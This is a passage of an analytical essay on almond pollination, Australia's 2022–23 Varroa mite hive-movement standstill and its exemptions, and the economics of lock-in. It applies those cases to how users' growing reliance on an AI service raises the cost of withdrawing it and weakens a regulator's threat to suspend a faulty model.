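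Part of the difficulty is probably producing enough bees. Unlike honey bees, blue orchard bees have no colonies to split, so a supplier would have to build up stocks over several seasons before the first big order. Alternatives to honey bees have worked for other crops. Rucker and colleagues note that two other kinds of managed bee pollinate most alfalfa seed in the Pacific Northwest, and that bumblebees pollinate greenhouse tomatoes. But neither crop needs two million hives' worth of insects in the same three weeks of winter, as almonds do.

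### Brushes and machines

People can also pollinate almonds by hand, but very slowly. *Pollination and Plant Resources Change the Nutritional Quality of Almonds* describes an experiment in a young orchard in 2008. Researchers collected pollen from unopened buds of a compatible variety, froze it, then thawed it in batches and dabbed it onto the flowers of selected trees with small brushes. They had to return every two or three days because new flowers kept opening.

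Pollinating almonds commercially by brush would cost much more than renting hives. Even if a worker needed only one hour per tree for the whole bloom, which is very optimistic for a mature tree, the work would cost $2,500 an acre at 125 trees an acre and $20 an hour. Two hives cost about $400. The Almond Board of California's *Digital Almanac 2025* (2025) values the 2024–25 crop at $4,093 an acre, so brushing would take over half the revenue. Covering every bearing acre in California at that rate would need more than a million people, each working 50 hours a week for three weeks.

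A machine that blew or sprayed pollen over the trees would save most of that labour. Someone would still have to collect and store enough compatible pollen beforehand, and the machine would have to get it onto the right part of thousands of flowers per tree, several times, in February weather. Growers would also need to own the machines before the year the bees failed, so as an emergency substitute, machines would have much the same problem of delay as blue orchard bees.

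### Trees that need fewer bees

The most serious substitute for rented honey bees is the self-fertile almond tree, which can set nuts with its own pollen. A grower can plant a whole orchard with one self-fertile variety and rent fewer hives. The main one in California is Independence, and fewer growers have planted another, Shasta.

Independence almond trees still benefit somewhat from bees. JCS Marketing's *Study Provides Beehive Stocking Rate Guidance for Almond Growers* describes a two-year experiment by Elina Niño, a bee specialist at UC Davis, and her colleagues. In the first year, they caged some Independence trees for four weeks to keep bees out. The trees that bees could visit yielded about 20 percent more nuts by weight.

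A caged tree still produced about five sixths of a full crop, whereas a conventional one would have produced very little. The withdrawal cost therefore falls from most of the crop to roughly a sixth of it, or about $680 an acre at the 2024–25 value. Renting a hive costs about $200, so growers of these trees still have good reason to use honey bees, but they could survive a year without them.

In the second year, the researchers compared three orchards, which had no hives, one hive and two hives per acre. They found economic gains from half a hive and from one, but no extra yield above one. With so few orchards, the effect of the bees is hard to separate from differences in soil or management. Beekman, a beekeeper, reported in February 2026 that Niño had reached a "clear" conclusion that self-fertile almonds still need one hive per acre to be profitable. A month later, the Almond Board of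 California, the industry's own body, updated its page *Almonds and Honey Bees* (2014). That page gives the recommendation from the same research as half a hive to one hive per acre, depending on local conditions.

The number of hives a grower needs to rent depends partly on how many bees visit from neighbouring land. In *Honey Bees & Pollination*, a set of conference slides, Lewis, Niño and colleagues (2025) calculate the gain from pollination in a self-fertile orchard with 130 trees an acre. If the neighbours' bees already amount to half a hive an acre, the grower gains $556 an acre without renting any hives, and renting one hive an acre for $200 raises the total to $1,313. Without visiting bees, one rented hive an acre brings in only $755, and the grower has to rent one and a half to reach $1,313.

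So the advice to rent one hive seems to assume that another half a hive's worth of bees will come free from neighbouring orchards. That supply will shrink if the neighbours also plant self-fertile trees and rent fewer hives. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in UC ANR's *Researchers Announce Findings on Self-Compatible Almond Variety*, the right number of hives depends on the surrounding landscape and will change as these varieties spread. The first growers to cut back on bees lose less by it than later ones will, because their neighbours are still renting hives.

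### The grower's sum

Whether a grower should plant these trees depends on the price of the nuts as well as the cost of bees. Champetier and colleagues assumed half a hive per acre, so a grower who switched from two hives would save the rent on one and a half, up to $300 an acre. But in 2018, Independence nuts sold for 18 cents a pound less than Nonpareil, or $410 an acre on an average yield of 2,280 pounds. The grower would therefore be $110 an acre worse off even after saving the full $300. If the orchard needs a full hive per acre, the grower saves only $209 at the 2025 fee and loses about $200, assuming the same nut prices and yield.

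This comparison is unfair to Independence, because an orchard planted only with Nonpareil would produce hardly any nuts. Conventional growers have to plant some rows with other varieties, which usually sell for less. Monterey, a common choice, averaged 40 cents a pound below Nonpareil. If half the trees are Monterey, the orchard's average price is 20 cents below Nonpareil, slightly less than the price of Independence. If a third are Monterey, Independence earns about $106 an acre less than the mixed orchard, but renting even one fewer hive per acre saves more than that.

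Champetier and colleagues make the same correction but don't quantify it, and they add that an orchard with a single variety is cheaper to spray and harvest. Some observers also credit Independence with higher yields. On these numbers, a self-fertile orchard was probably already worth planting for many growers in 2018. Champetier and colleagues suspect that the largest obstacle was that nobody knew what its yields, costs and prices would be over the life of the trees.

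Growers have since planted a fair number of self-fertile almond trees. About 5 percent of almond acreage was self-fertile in 2018, and West Coast Nut gives 7.1 percent for the 2024 bloom. The 2024 figure is probably too low, because it matches the result of dividing the roughly 98,000 self-fertile acres reported in a voluntary survey by California's entire bearing acreage, and the survey covers only about three quarters of the orchards. USDA NASS counted 82,842 self-fertile acres among the 981,465 bearing acres reported in 2022, or 8.4 percent. Adding the trees from 2020 and 2021, which have since begun to bear, raises the share for 2024 to almost 10 percent, before allowing for removals. Independence, a self-fertile variety, made up about 14 percent of the 2024–25 crop by weight, up from almost nothing ten years earlier.

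### Waiting for the old trees to die

An almond tree produces for about 25 years. A grower can't switch to self-fertile trees each time the price of bees goes up, because replacing an orchard means losing three or four harvests while the new trees grow. It makes most sense to switch when the old trees are due to be replaced anyway.

That makes the switch to self-fertile trees very slow. In the year to May 2025, nurseries sold enough trees to plant about 35,000 acres, according to USDA NASS's *2025 California Almond Nursery Sales Report* (2026). The state has an estimated 1,385,870 bearing acres, according to the Almond Board of California's *USDA Forecasts Slightly Smaller Almond Crop* (2026). At that pace, replanting them all would take about 40 years even if growers bought only self-fertile trees, which made up 38 percent of the acreage planted in 2021. Growers have lately been removing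 younger orchards as well, probably because of low almond prices and scarce water. If they replant, the switch could speed up a little. The comparison with software is weak here, since an office can replace a computer system in far less than 25 years.

Self-fertile trees may help growers who don't plant them by lowering the fee for hives. Champetier and colleagues cite a simulation in which the fee per hive falls by 13 percent when these varieties spread to 11 percent of the bearing acreage. At the 2025 fee, that would save $27 a hive, or $54 an acre for a neighbour who still rents two hives per acre. The effect is likely to be smaller if self-fertile trees need a whole hive per acre, because each acre of them then frees one hive instead of one and a half. A lower fee also gives growers less reason to plant more self-fertile trees. Fees rose in 2025, when adoption was already close to 11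 percent, but a great many bees had just died. The rise doesn't refute the simulation, which estimates the effect of self-fertile trees with other things equal.

Newer varieties could remove the price penalty. USDA ARS's *Introducing 'USDA-ARS Parpareil'* announces a self-fertile almond, approved for release in July 2025, whose quality its breeders say rivals Nonpareil's. Two companies have edited Nonpareil's genes so that it can pollinate itself, and Ag Alert reports that both expect to start commercial deliveries in 2027. Exporting the nuts may be manageable, since JCS Marketing (2026) reports that Japan and Australia, among others, don't class simple gene edits as genetic modification, and that the European Union and China have routes for importing modified foods.

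Trees delivered in 2027 would bear their first commercial crop in about 2030. A grower who plants conventional trees that year, perhaps to see how the new ones perform first, will probably rent two hives an acre until the early 2050s.

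## What happened when Australia ordered beehives to stay put?

Growers with conventional almond trees have to rent bees every year. In June 2022, a few weeks before the almonds flowered, the government of New South Wales ordered beekeepers not to move any hives in the state. It was trying to eradicate the parasitic Varroa mite. Australia had been the only continent without the mite for decades, according to The Conversation's *Australia has already spent over $100 million dealing with Varroa mite* (2026).

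The mites turned up in "sentinel" hives, which the authorities keep at the Port of Newcastle to detect foreign pests early, and a laboratory identified them on 22 June. Trucked hives can spread mites much faster and further than flying bees, according to the *National Varroa Mite (Varroa destructor) Response Plan* (2024). A standstill was the obvious response, but Australian almonds bloom in August, and the orchards needed 250,000 hives in 2021–22, up from 17,500 in 2000–01, according to conference slides by Hayes (2023).

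### Permits after four weeks

The standstill threatened orchards on both sides of the state's southern border. Growers in Victoria, who produced about 60 percent of the country's almonds, normally rented hives from four states. In July, Victorian officials said they would admit none from New South Wales. The Almond Board of Australia, which represents growers, estimated that Victorian orchards would be up to 80,000 hives short and warned of losses of at least A$400 million. That is nearly half the value of the whole 2022 crop, and the board was lobbying for an exemption when it gave the figure.

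New South Wales made its own exemption on 20 July, four weeks after the laboratory identified the mites. The standstill remained the general rule, but registered commercial beekeepers could now move hives within low-risk areas under conditions set by the state's Department of Primary Industries (NSW DPI, 2022). They had to take an online course, declare each movement, and test their hives by washing samples of bees in alcohol to dislodge any mites. Hives near known infestations still couldn't move. An individual who broke the rules risked a fine of up to A$1.1 million or three years in prison.

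The department said it had a responsibility to support the state's farms as well as to fight the mite. By January 2024, moving hives under declaration had become routine. Beekeepers had filed 12,688 declarations covering about 1.5 million hives, a total that presumably includes the same hive each time it moved.

### Victoria keeps its border closed

The Almond Board proposed a compromise for Victoria in which some remote orchards along the River Murray would take hives only from New South Wales, keeping those bees apart from all others. The nearest known mites were more than 700 kilometres from any almond orchard. Tim Jackson, the board's chief executive, conceded that officials could rightly scrap the plan in a day if mites were found further afield.

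Victoria refused. By August its growers lacked 50,000 hives, a third of the number they needed, according to The New Daily's *Bee shortage agitates almond industry*. Jackson warned that the country might lose 30,000 tonnes of almonds. At 2022 prices those would have been worth about A$184 million, less than half the loss the board had warned of a few weeks earlier.

Jackson accused the states of putting themselves ahead of the national interest. But Victoria had more to lose from admitting the hives than New South Wales had from moving them, because New South Wales already had the mite and Victoria, as far as anyone knew, did not. If infested hives had entered Victoria, its beekeepers would have borne much of the cost.

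Some of the larger Victorian growers had less than half the usual five or six hives per hectare, according to INC, the international trade body for nuts and dried fruit. The usual rate is a little over two hives an acre, about the same as in California. Few growers would choose to halve it, so the border closure should have been an unusually good test of how many bees almonds need.

### Two poor harvests

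Wind, hail and floods hit the growing districts that season, which made it hard to isolate the effect of keeping hives in place. The national crop fell by 21 percent, from 140,963 tonnes in 2022 to 110,707 in 2023, according to Hort Innovation's *2023/24 Australian Horticulture Statistics Handbook*. The drop of about 30,000 tonnes matches Jackson's warning almost exactly, but it is poor evidence that he was right, because the crop also shrank where growers had been able to bring in bees under permit.

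The almond crop in New South Wales fell by 27 percent, to 18,600 tonnes, according to *Horticulture*, a review by the state's agriculture department, NSW DPIRD. The department attributes the fall to cool, wet weather at critical times. Subtracting New South Wales from the national totals gives a fall of about 20 percent for the rest of the country. Victoria grew more than half of that remainder, but its harvest could have fallen by more than 20 percent if South Australia's fell by less. The state figures are also unreliable, because the department credits New South Wales with 29 percent of the national crop, while 18,600 tonnes would be only about 17 percent.

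The state that let its hives move therefore seems to have done no better than the rest of the country, and a shortage of bees was probably not the main cause of the bad year. Select Harvests (2023), an almond company whose own crop fell by 30 percent, blamed a third year of La Niña, a weather pattern that brought cool, wet conditions, and reported low yields in every growing region. The missing hives may still have reduced Victoria's crop considerably. The flooding was worst in the eastern districts, so orchards in New South Wales may have had worse weather. Mundus Agri, a trade news service, reported that the Almond Board cut its forecast for the 2023 crop by a quarter for reasons that included bad weather and too few hives.

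Even so, Victorian growers lost a third of their hives, and the crop loss that can be attributed to this was far less than a third. The first hives in an orchard presumably do most of the pollinating, and growers elsewhere choose the number partly by habit. Removing part of a service may cost much less per hive than removing all of it. The industry gave little hint of this in its warnings, and the Victorian government was able to keep its ban in place through the bloom.

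### Mites reach the orchards

A year later, on 27 June 2023, the National Management Group (2023), the committee that oversees such campaigns, judged that eradication was still feasible and worth the cost. Its members come from governments and the affected industries, and the almond growers' board is among those sharing the cost, according to *Varroa Mite Response Arrangements*, a summary from South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA).

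Officials then found mites around Kempsey, on the north coast of New South Wales. Many beekeepers had already driven hives from there to pollinate almonds and canola. On 24 August NSW DPI (2023) announced that it had traced hives from the Kempsey region to Euston and Euroley, in the south of the state, and found mites in them. It soon found more at Balranald and Nericon. On 1 September NSW DPI (2023) acknowledged that the orchards in these areas were hosting the largest concentration of managed hives in Australia.

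Under the normal rules, no hive within 25 kilometres of an infested site could move. But the almonds had nearly finished flowering, and the bees would soon run out of food. Keeping the hives in place could now spread the mite to new colonies, because hungry bees fly further, rob weaker hives and may leave in swarms.

So the department relaxed the rules again. On 29 August it let beekeepers take hives out of the outer surveillance zones, and three days later it extended this to parts of the inner eradication zones, with conditions based on distance from an infested site. Hives within three kilometres of a site still couldn't leave, and officials began killing those colonies in stages, starting with the infested ones.

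Almond growers gained little from this second exemption, because bees had already pollinated their trees. Select Harvests expected no effect on that year's pollination, according to Stockhead, a financial news site. Unlike the 2022 permits, which had protected a crop, the 2023 permits mainly let beekeepers disperse a dangerous concentration of hives brought together for pollination.

On 1 September the management group still intended to continue eradication. On 19 September it decided that eradication was no longer technically feasible (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, *Varroa destructor*, 2023).

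### Why eradication failed

No country had ever eradicated the mite, so the odds were poor from the start. By the time the campaign stopped, it had cost A$101 million, according to the NSW Government's *National industries and governments decide to transition varroa mite program*, and response teams had killed about 47,000 hives. The government gave three reasons for stopping: some beekeepers had skipped compulsory tests or moved hives illegally, the infestation was wider and older than anybody had thought, and the control area, by then over 16,000 square kilometres, had stretched the teams to their limit.

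I think the undetected spread was the most important of these. A colony can carry mites for one or two years before the damage becomes obvious. Hives next to the sentinel hives at Newcastle held more mites than the sentinels did, which suggested that the pest had come from heavily infested colonies further north, probably months earlier. Response teams also found mites in 26 wild honey bee colonies, and permits could not stop wild bees from moving.

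After the Kempsey outbreak, officials discovered that many beekeepers had not been complying with requirements meant to expose unknown infestations, which made the hidden spread harder to find. By January 2024 investigators had issued 31 penalty notices and were taking three cases to court, but the amount of illegal movement is hard to estimate because those figures cover only the people they caught.

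The government's list of causes doesn't include lawful pollination traffic, although that traffic carried mites across the state and into the country's densest concentration of hives. The government may have been slow to include it because it had authorised the traffic. However, the hives left Kempsey before anyone had found mites there, so the beekeepers who moved them didn't necessarily break any rule, and an earlier test at Kempsey would have stopped the move.

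Without the almond trade, the Kempsey outbreak would probably have stayed regional for longer, and the teams would have had fewer places to search. But they had already missed a large outbreak at Kempsey, and there may have been others. I suspect that moving hives for pollination ended the eradication effort sooner, perhaps much sooner, but that the effort was already unlikely to succeed.

### The review that beekeepers are still waiting for

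In March 2026, the Australian Honey Bee Industry Council (AHBIC, 2026) was still calling on the federal government to publish a comprehensive review of lessons learned. The government had by then investigated where the mites came from, which is a different question from whether the response worked.

The closest thing to an official review is a talk by Chris Anderson, the deputy chief plant protection officer of New South Wales, in the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *What can we learn from the response to Varroa destructor in Australia* (2025). Anderson helped run the response, but his account is fairly candid.

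Anderson begins with a shortage of staff and equipment, which kept teams from searching for mites, destroying managed hives and poisoning wild colonies across the whole area at the same time, as the plan required. Searching slowed while they concentrated on other tasks. The number of known infested sites rose quickly to about 100 by August 2022 and then hardly changed until the new year, which looked like success. Le Feuvre (2022), for the beekeepers' council, told an industry meeting that November that the outbreak had been "delimited by early August", meaning officials had mapped its edges. The slides from that presentation also list a new detection in mid-November.

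The state then moved from an emergency team to an ordinary programme, which had less access to extra staff. Early in 2023 it got better at finding mites, and the area under eradication measures grew from 2 percent of the state to 6 percent by September. The share of registered beekeepers affected rose from one in six to one in three. Many stopped believing official assurances that eradication was on track because they kept hearing of new outbreaks. Anderson links the poor compliance partly to this loss of trust.

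Anderson concludes that a response leader who can't resource the plan as designed should immediately reconsider whether eradication is feasible. Leaders should also measure whether the mite is retreating, separately from how many hives the teams have inspected or destroyed, and should take advice from experts outside the operation. Anderson adds that agencies should treat the consent of the people affected as a separate condition of success. These lessons don't address the pollination permits, but the false plateau matters for the permits too, because officials used the same incomplete searches to judge which areas were low-risk.

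### What the exemptions depended on

The 2022 permits were a reasonable gamble. The mites found at the orchards a year later came from recently arrived hives, so the first season's exemption seems to have done no comparable harm. But the system could stop only hives that failed a test or came from places where someone had already found mites. It offered little protection against an undetected outbreak in a district where beekeepers weren't testing.

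Almond growers had the strongest case for an exemption, but moving hives for them would also be the most dangerous if the map was wrong. They needed more hives than anyone else, all at once, so exempting them meant gathering colonies from distant districts and sending them away again a few weeks later. An authority that grants exemptions according to economic need may release the riskiest part of a service first. The bloom also limited the time for a decision. Jackson gave officials a week to ten days to find a solution, but mites can stay hidden for a year.

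A regulator who suspended a faulty AI model might face similar requests for exemptions, perhaps from hospitals or payment firms that could show real harm from going without it. The regulator would have to decide before knowing how far the fault extended, and would have to rely on users to report problems. The comparison is weaker on the physical side, because bees kept in place can run out of food and leave, and a suspended model has no equivalent problem. The company that runs the model can usually end an exemption by cutting access, without having to find trucks and fresh pasture as a beekeeper would. One user's exemption also doesn't necessarily expose other users to the fault, whereas a hive full of mites exposes the hives around it.

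The paperwork was probably the most useful part of the Australian permits. Officials used the movement declarations to connect the hives at Euston to an infested site near Kempsey, and could then test other hives that had left the same region. They had no such records for hives that were moved illegally. A total ban, with no lawful way to reach the orchards, might well have led more beekeepers to move hives illegally, since their income for the season depended on getting there.

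## Why does the cost of withdrawing a service grow as people rely on it?

The government of New South Wales kept beehives in place for four weeks before it let commercial beekeepers move them again. It could have held out longer if almond growers had had another way to pollinate their trees. How long a user or an authority can do without a service depends on a few quantities, which a simple formula combines:

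*W* = *v*(1 − *f*)*T* + *R*

Here *W* is the withdrawal cost, *v* is the value of the service per day, and *f* is the fraction of the work that fallback capacity can cover. *T* is the number of days until a replacement works, and *R* is the cost of putting it in place.

Suppose an insurance office uses an AI service worth $100 a day. When it signs up, its clerks could still do 80 percent of the work without it, and hiring people for the rest would take 30 days. If hiring itself costs nothing, withdrawing the service would cost $100 × 0.2 × 30, or $600. Suppose also that the share of the work the clerks could do shrinks by a fifth each year, as they leave or get out of practice, and that hiring takes 30 days longer each year because fewer people know the work.

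| Years of use | Fallback capacity | Days until a replacement works | Withdrawal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30 | $600 |
| 1 | 64% | 60 | $2,160 |
| 2 | 51% | 90 | $4,392 |
| 3 | 41% | 120 | $7,085 |
| 4 | 33% | 150 | $10,085 |
| 5 | 26% | 180 | $13,281 |

After five years the service is still worth $100 a day, but stopping it costs 22 times as much as it did at the start. The shrinking fallback alone would have raised the cost to about $2,200, and the longer delay alone would have raised it to $3,600. Together they raise it much more, because the office loses more money each day and for more days.

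Suppose the service has a 5 percent chance of causing a data leak that would do $100,000 of damage, so the expected harm of keeping it is $5,000. Stopping the service costs less than that for the first two years, but more by the third. An office that compares the two amounts will then keep the service, even though it is as dangerous as before.

The yearly rates in this example are invented, and an office that kept its clerks in practice could hold the cost near $600. The formula also fits an orchard badly. Once the bloom is over, a replacement that arrives five months late costs no more than one that arrives a month late. A conventional almond orchard also has almost no fallback from the start, so its fallback can't shrink much over time.

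### Cheap at first, expensive later

Part of the cost of leaving comes from what a customer has invested in one seller. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes a switching cost as an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again with a new one. Examples include learning to use a software package and closing one bank account to open another.

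*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey, begins with two identical firms that compete for one customer over two years. Neither can commit in the first year to a price for the second. Suppose serving the customer costs either firm $100 a year, and switching firms costs the customer $30. In the second year, the firm that has the customer can charge just under $130, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would cost the customer $130 in total. Both firms expect this, so they compete for the customer in the first year until the price falls to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

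In this model, lock-in doesn't harm buyers, even if they never think about the second year. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that real markets usually work so well. Firms with locked-in customers often concentrate on charging them more and compete less for other firms' customers. The odd pattern of prices also misleads people. In Klemperer's example, a cheap printer with expensive ink leads buyers to choose too good a printer and then use it too little.

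Switching costs probably raise prices on balance, but the evidence is more limited than the theory. One estimate in the survey is that switching banks in Norway costs about 4 percent of a customer's loan. Another is that American households act as if changing breakfast cereal costs them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. A good deal of that figure may reflect households' preference for their old cereal.

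Any early discount compensates the buyer for higher prices later, but it doesn't compensate anyone else. If a fault in the AI service exposes the medical records of the office's clients, the clients suffer because the office is stuck with the service, even though they received none of the discount.

Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish learning costs from transaction costs. Somebody who has returned rented equipment to one firm and rented from another must repeat the transaction to switch back. Somebody who has learned to use two products can move between them freely, as long as they remember what they learned. The office paid long ago to train its clerks, and if they forget how to assess a claim, it will have to pay again. Its withdrawal cost can therefore rise even if no seller does anything to keep its business.

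### Alternatives that nobody improves

The delay before a replacement works also depends on what other users choose. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everybody joins it, whether or not it is the better side. Paying a few drivers to switch sides would then achieve very little.

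His formal model has two technologies and two types of adopter, who prefer different technologies and arrive in random order. Suppose one type values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. These people choose A until B is more than 20 adopters ahead. After that, B is better even for them, so everybody chooses B and its lead can only grow. When the lead reaches 100, it takes a subsidy of more than 8 to get one of them to choose A, and at 200 it takes more than 18.

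Arthur (1989) concludes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome. Something similar could happen to the insurance office. If most insurers use AI, software firms have less reason to update the tools that human assessors need, and colleges have less reason to train assessors. Even if the office never dismissed a clerk, its human fallback would become slower and harder to staff.

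Arthur mentions hydroelectric power as a technology that gets more expensive as it spreads, because the good dam sites run out. Rented hives also get more expensive as demand grows, and rising fees gave almond growers a reason to plant self-fertile trees. If an AI service gets cheaper and better as it spreads, rising prices won't give its users a similar reason to depend on it less, although shortages of chips or electricity could raise its price as a shortage of hives does.

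Klemperer notes that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the most famous example of this account, the QWERTY keyboard, and doubt that such effects matter much in general, though he thinks this broader doubt is probably a minority view. Much of their dispute with other economists is over whether markets get stuck with inferior technologies, which matters less for withdrawal. Even if AI is the best way to assess claims, the alternatives will deteriorate once people stop using them, and the office will have trouble if it ever has to stop using AI.

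### The printing press

A beekeeper who demanded an extra $100 a hive as the almond buds were opening would be attempting hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the classic account of hold-up, with a printing press as its main example.

The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim financial trouble and cut the payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will lose less by accepting than by refusing. The owner could therefore lose up to $2,000 a day, even if many publishers competed for the press before it was installed.

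The owner can also press the publisher for better terms. A newspaper with no other press available loses so much from even a short stoppage that the owner can credibly threaten to take the press away, even though doing so would be illegal. According to Klein and colleagues, this may be why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book can come out a few weeks late, and any press in the country can print it. In the formula, the newspaper has a much larger loss for each day of delay.

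Contracts can't cover everything, and whoever owns an asset controls every use of it that the contract leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) consider a publisher that wants a second print run when the contract mentions only one. The owner of the press decides whether to print it and can ask for a good share of the profit. Their longer example is about insurance, where an independent agent owns the list of clients and an employed agent doesn't. An office might likewise ask who owns the record of its past claims. If only the AI company has a usable record of how those claims were decided, the office will find it hard to start again elsewhere.

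Buyers who foresee hold-up can protect themselves by signing a long contract with fixed prices, dealing with a seller who wants their future business, or keeping a second supplier. Klein and colleagues add that a publisher may maintain standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. They consider this wasteful because the publisher spends real resources only to improve its position in a dispute. When a service may turn out to be dangerous, standby facilities also provide a fallback if it has to be withdrawn, so they could be worth much more than hold-up theory implies.

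Protection against hold-up can make withdrawal harder. With a five-year contract at a guaranteed price, the office has less reason to keep its clerks. If it lets them go and a regulator halts the service in the third year, it will have no clerks to do the work.

### The fee after five years

Bargaining determines how much a seller can gain from a buyer's dependence. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) starts from what each side would have if they failed to agree, now usually called the disagreement point. He assumes that both sides are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other. He shows that, under a few further conditions, the only solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. When the two sides can pay each other in money, each gains the same amount.

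Suppose the office and the AI company are negotiating a fee for the next 30 days. The service is worth $3,000 to the office over that time and costs the company $300 to run. At first, the clerks can do $2,400 worth of the work without a deal, so a deal creates only $300 of extra value (3,000 − 300 − 2,400). The two sides split this equally, so the fee is the company's $300 cost plus $150, or $450. Five years later, the clerks can do only $786 worth of the work. A deal now creates about $1,914 of extra value, each side gets $957, and the fee is $1,257, almost three times as much for the same service.

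This calculation uses the fallback as the disagreement point. Another company's offer would work differently. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes models in which two sides take turns making offers, and either can quit and take its best alternative elsewhere. In these models, the alternative affects the result only if it is better than what that side would get by bargaining.

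At a fee of $1,257, the office keeps $1,743 of the service's value. If a rival company offers the same service for $1,500, the office would keep only $1,500 by switching, so it has no reason to leave and the fee stays the same. If the rival charges $1,000, the office would keep $2,000 by switching, so the first company has to match that price. An outside offer therefore changes the fee only when it is better for the office than the current deal. In a laboratory test, *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), this rule predicted people's deals well compared with the older method of treating every outside offer as a disagreement point.

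Almond growers can depend heavily on bees and still pay a moderate fee because competition among beekeepers keeps the price down. Competition limits the price less for an office with few AI companies to choose from, particularly if switching between them is expensive.

In the model of Binmore and colleagues, the split also depends on patience, and the more patient side gets more of the gain. If the office's discount rate is three times the company's, the office gets about a quarter. An office with unpaid claims piling up is likely to be the less patient side.

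### Keeping the clerks for another year

The office could avoid some of the later trouble when it decides whether to let its clerks go. Economists worked out the relevant theory for land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates a model that he and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974. In the first of two periods, someone decides whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it for the time being. Development is permanent and its future benefits are uncertain, but the uncertainty will clear up before the second period. Preserving the land keeps both choices open until then.

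The same reasoning applies to the clerks. Suppose that dismissing them now saves $10,000 this year, after severance pay. Next year, not having them will save $20,000 if the AI service proves sound, but there is a one in five chance that the service has a serious fault and not having them costs $60,000.

The office can expect to gain more by waiting a year before deciding whether to dismiss the clerks. By then it will know whether the service is sound, and will dismiss them only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 20,000, or $16,000. Dismissing them now is worth $14,000 over the two years, which includes an expected gain of $4,000 next year (0.8 × 20,000 − 0.2 × 60,000). An analyst who works only with averages would value waiting at that same $4,000, and would therefore recommend dismissing the clerks now.

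The option value is $12,000, the difference between the $16,000 and the $4,000 that the analyst assigned to waiting. The office should keep its clerks for the year unless dismissing them at once would save more than $12,000. Fisher shows that option value is never negative. In their original article, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher conclude that in such cases efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

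Waiting has value only if the office learns something from it, and the office can learn more easily than a landowner can. It can start using the AI service immediately and postpone only the dismissals, so it finds out about the service's faults while the clerks are still there. But dismissing clerks is less final than building on a valley, which reduces the value of waiting. The office can usually hire again, at some cost and after some delay. An almond orchard is more like the fishing fleets that an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis gives as an example of an investment that owners can't readily turn to another use.

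The calculation also depends on the one in five chance of a fault, which nobody knows early on. This is Croy's objection to Collingridge. Option value is a reason for the office to pay something for flexibility, and the office can calculate how much if it can estimate the risk.

### Everyone needs a replacement at once

An office that estimates its own cost of giving up the service will probably assume that no one else is giving it up at the same time. But if a regulator halts the service for everybody, or the service fails everywhere, all the users will be looking for assessors in the same week.

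Suppose 50 offices have no clerks left, and recruiters can staff one office every three days after a shutdown. If the offices are staffed in random order, the average wait is 76.5 days. If one more office dismisses its clerks before the shutdown, the average wait rises to 78 days. At $100 a day, that office's expected cost is $7,800. The other 50 offices each wait 1.5 days longer on average, which costs them $7,500 in total. The office takes account of only its own cost, which is about half of the total cost of its decision.

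The offices can therefore each make a sensible decision and still have too little backup as a group. Growers and beekeepers faced a version of this problem in early 2025, when many of them were looking for hives at the same time.

### A threat nobody believes

A high withdrawal cost can also make a service more dangerous. Suppose a regulator may stop the AI service if it is unsafe, and the company could remove the $5,000 hazard by spending $1,000. In the first year, stopping the service would cost users $600, so the company presumably fixes the fault if its business is worth more than $1,000. After five years, stopping the service would cost users $13,281. The company knows that no sensible regulator would impose that cost to avoid $5,000 of harm, so the threat of a shutdown gives it no reason to spend the $1,000.

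The regulator has the same legal power as before, but it now deters only hazards that would do more than $13,281 of harm, and that threshold rises with every clerk who leaves. Fines, lawsuits, reputation and the company's own conscience may still provide some deterrence.

Governments have long had this problem with banks. They want bankers to believe that a reckless bank will fail, but when a large one is about to collapse, a rescue often does less damage. Acharya and Yorulmazer, in a Bank of England working paper, show that small banks can benefit from rescues too if enough of them get into trouble together. Healthy banks can buy the failed ones when there are only a few, but when many fail, the regulator does better to rescue some or all of them, so each bank is safer if it takes the same risks as the others.

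Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, make a similar argument about banks that fund long-term investments with short-term loans. If all banks do this, the authorities have little choice but to intervene, which makes it profitable for each bank to do the same. Before the 2008 financial crisis, commercial banks had promised support to investment vehicles that had almost no capital. According to Farhi and Tirole, these vehicles relied on loans with an average term of less than a month.

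AI users may have the same incentive. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI can't expect a regulator to keep a faulty service running for its sake alone, but it can be fairly confident that the regulator will do so if every insurer in the country has made the same change. Regulators may be even more tempted to let an unsafe AI service continue than to rescue banks, because a bank rescue usually needs public money and letting the service run doesn't.

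A customer that relies on a service is also less able to pressure its vendor with threats. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to watch the vendor. Evidence of harm is useful to the customer only if the customer can act on it, for example by leaving or winning compensation. The model divides the share of a loss that the customer can recover by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. A locked-in customer therefore watches less closely, and the vendor does less to prevent harm because it is less likely to be caught.

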